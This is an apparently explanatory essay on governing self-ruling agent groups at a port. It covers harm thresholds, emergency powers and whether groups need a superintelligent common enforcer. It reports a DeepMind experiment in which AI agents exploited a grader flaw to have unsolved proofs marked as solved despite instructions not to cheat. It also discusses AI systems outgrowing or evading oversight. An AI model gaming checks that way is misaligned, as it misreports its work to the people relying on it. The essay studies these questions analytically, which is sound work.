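| Risk of harm that nobody could undo | Ignore fuel alarms when a ship is late | A plausible route to an explosion, confirmed by an independent engineer | Stop refuelling until the equipment passes inspection | A duty officer at once, then the adjudicator within a day |

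A and C should not authorise any of these measures, because they compete with B for berths. The adjudicator has to be independent for the same reason.

Harm to outsiders is the least controversial ground for interference, and under John Stuart Mill's harm principle it is the only one. But almost every internal rule delays somebody a little, so the port needs a threshold. It also needs to compare the delays with what would have happened without B's rule, since A could have had to wait in a busy month anyway. A fee is less intrusive than an order to repeal the rule because B can still keep bookings late if doing so is worth the fee.

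Kukathas would object most to interference over severe harm to members. His Federation lets outsiders help a victim who appoints them, but he admits that some victims cannot ask, and that outsiders have no right to enter a group to look for them. If only E could complain about the storm rule, B could silence it by threatening to end its access to berths. The port should therefore let anyone report harm, but limit the panel to evidence about the alleged harm. The panel would not need to read all of B's messages to find out whether a ferry spent the night at anchor in a gale.

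Waiting last in ordinary weather isn't severe harm, so this ground gives the port no reason to reorder B's queue. But if a protected rule of the federation guarantees the ability to leave, the port can void the part of B's ban on outside messages that hides offers from E. B can still forbid E's agents to share its prices.

The port doesn't have to prove harm when B breaches a protected rule, so this ground for interfering is easy to abuse. A and C could declare their preferred queue a protected rule and then use it against B. Only rules that the federation protected before the dispute began should count.

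With harm that nobody could undo, waiting for proof may mean waiting for the explosion. Suppose a halt to refuelling costs B €5,000 a day and an explosion would cause €20 million of damage. Counting only money, a one-day halt is worthwhile if it prevents a daily risk above

5,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.025%

or one in 4,000. Possible deaths would justify acting on a smaller risk. But an official who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost anything this way, so the port should require a specific account of how the harm would happen and have someone independent check it.

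### Emergency powers

The duty officer who stops the refuelling is using an emergency power, which lets its holder act before the usual checks. Like the tug agent's power to move ships during a fire, this power needs a named holder and must end automatically. The port should also define in advance what triggers it, what it covers and who reviews its use.

Suppose B's agents suddenly start cancelling other companies' bookings, and nobody knows why. The officer could be allowed to step in once the agents cancel 50 such bookings in one minute. Software can measure this, whereas a trigger such as "a serious threat" would let the officer decide how much power to claim. The officer could suspend the agents' ability to cancel bookings, but could not read B's plans, reorder its queue or rewrite its rules. The suspension would end after six hours unless someone other than the officer renewed it.

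Automatic triggers produce false alarms. Software that checks every minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If one in 100,000 gives a false alarm, B will lose its access about five times a year, for roughly 32 hours in total. Requiring a second, independent sign of trouble would prevent most of these suspensions but might delay the response to a real attack.

Within a week, a panel that does not include the officer should determine whether the trigger was met and whether the officer stayed within the limits of the power. B should receive compensation for a false alarm, and the port should delete any data it collected that the review no longer needs.

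Emergency powers often become permanent through renewals. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. When it ended two years later, a new law kept versions of several emergency powers until the end of 2020. Parliament later extended them and made them permanent in 2021. The same thing could happen at the port without anyone planning it. A might come to like the shorter queues while B is suspended, or the officer might lower the trigger from 50 cancellations to 20 after a few quiet months.

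The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger majority for each renewal of emergency powers. In a federation of 20 enclaves, the first renewal might need 12 votes, the second 14 and the third 16. This makes it harder to prolong an emergency, but a majority could still write the same powers into the ordinary rules. The port should therefore apply its normal amendment procedure to any emergency measure that someone wants to keep, and vote only after the emergency ends.

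### Whether the groups need a common enforcer

Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether self-governing groups need a single enforcer above them. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, debated this in a published conversation with plex, who has worked in AI safety for about a decade.

Tang proposes starting with existing communities and giving each an AI steward, which Tang calls a *kami*, that helps its members cooperate and cares only about that community. Tang thinks moral questions are fairly easy to settle within one small community but much harder to settle for everyone at once. Communities would deal with shared problems at the next level up, much as in the nested institutions that Ostrom studied. People would practise on current systems, such as recommendation algorithms, before anyone built more powerful ones.

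Plex doubts that the stewards would stay within their limits, because groups that put more of their resources into competing will outgrow groups that put more into caring for people. A rule that every group must look after people would not be enough, since groups would do as little as they could to comply. Plex therefore wants a system at the top that can punish groups for abandoning the values they agreed to protect.

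Suppose A's enclave grows by 10% a year and B's by 8%, because B spends more on crew safety. If they start at the same size, A will have 63% of their combined resources after 30 years and 86% after 100. A common rule that made both spend the same would remove A's advantage. But the argument depends on how much protection costs and how fast groups grow. If better safety attracted customers, B might grow faster than A. Tang expects AI systems that people can steer to offer better economic returns. Plex expects the opposite. In Chassang's simulation, farms gradually stopped sharing their beer with humans, a small example of the pattern that worries plex.

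Tang and plex agree that a group willing to put everything into winning would prevail if nobody could punish it. But Tang expects the other groups to be able to restrain it together, especially if defence is easier than attack. As a precedent, Tang cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries committed to phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals before replacements were viable at scale. Plex replies that no country has given up a technology as valuable as advanced AI, and that a group needs fewer resources to hide its growing ambitions than others need to detect them.

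In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment that bears on both positions. A hundred agents worked on 71 mathematics problems under instructions not to cheat. After 57 minutes they had solved 37, and one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to get the other 34 marked as solved. 14% of the agents cheated, including 5% who hesitated first. Another 24% objected by warning their peers, reporting the flaw or refusing to continue, and the remaining 62% never noticed.

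The objectors could not remove a false proof or penalise a cheat, and nobody was monitoring their complaints as they came in. They defended the rules without being told to, which gives Tang some reason for hope. The outcome supports plex's view that good intentions are not enough without enforcement. But the experiment doesn't show whether enforcement has to come from above, because the agents could not enforce the rules themselves.

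Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a common enforcer for a distant future in which people settle other stars. News of an attack on another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, so the threat of punishment would not deter attackers. Every probe would therefore carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI named after Nozick's "nightwatchman state" and able to overpower anyone in the new colony. It would stop the colonists from seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, but would otherwise let them govern themselves.

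Forethought acknowledges that a badly chosen code could last indefinitely and that surveillance might have to cover every large industrial site. Identical nightwatchmen would also share any fault. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design everywhere, there is a 1% chance that every colony loses its protection. With ten independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to

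1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

although each flaw would affect only a tenth of the colonies. Several designs are safer if a failure harms only the colony where it occurs, but more dangerous if any one colony could destroy all the others.

The nightwatchman has few duties but overwhelming force, and whoever captured it could use that force for anything. Nozick's argument that a minimal state would be an unattractive target for people seeking power, because controlling it would gain them little, therefore doesn't hold for the nightwatchman. Kukathas's objection to a final authority applies strongly. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman could enforce only the narrow code. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, though this would end the protection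 against astronomical suffering.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar system to keep the peace on Earth. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus, and an agreed process would resolve ambiguities. One system might decide on an action, another check that it was within the rules, and a third carry it out. One commenter doubted that powerful states would defer to an impartial judge, since they have rarely deferred to human ones. Another asked what states would do when negotiations failed if war was no longer possible.

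All these proposals try to prevent catastrophes while leaving groups free in other respects. Some of the disagreements between them are about facts, which experiments could help to settle:

| Disagreement | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Do groups that protect people fall behind? | Long simulations with several enclaves that vary the cost of protection |
| Can groups stop cheating without a common enforcer? | A repeat of DeepMind's experiment in which agents can remove false proofs in some runs and an outside enforcer can do so in others |
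| Can outsiders tell when a group drops its limits? | Audits in which some enclaves secretly relax their rules |
| Will a powerful enforcer keep to narrow duties? | Trials that give it opportunities and incentives to exceed them |

Tang hopes that simulated contests between groups will test some of these arguments. Plex agrees that they could provide useful data, but warns that a system that knows it can defeat its overseers may behave differently from anything in a small trial. Testing would be easier at the port, because researchers could use the agents and booking software that the companies plan to use, and could start with an enforcer that can only suspend a booking.
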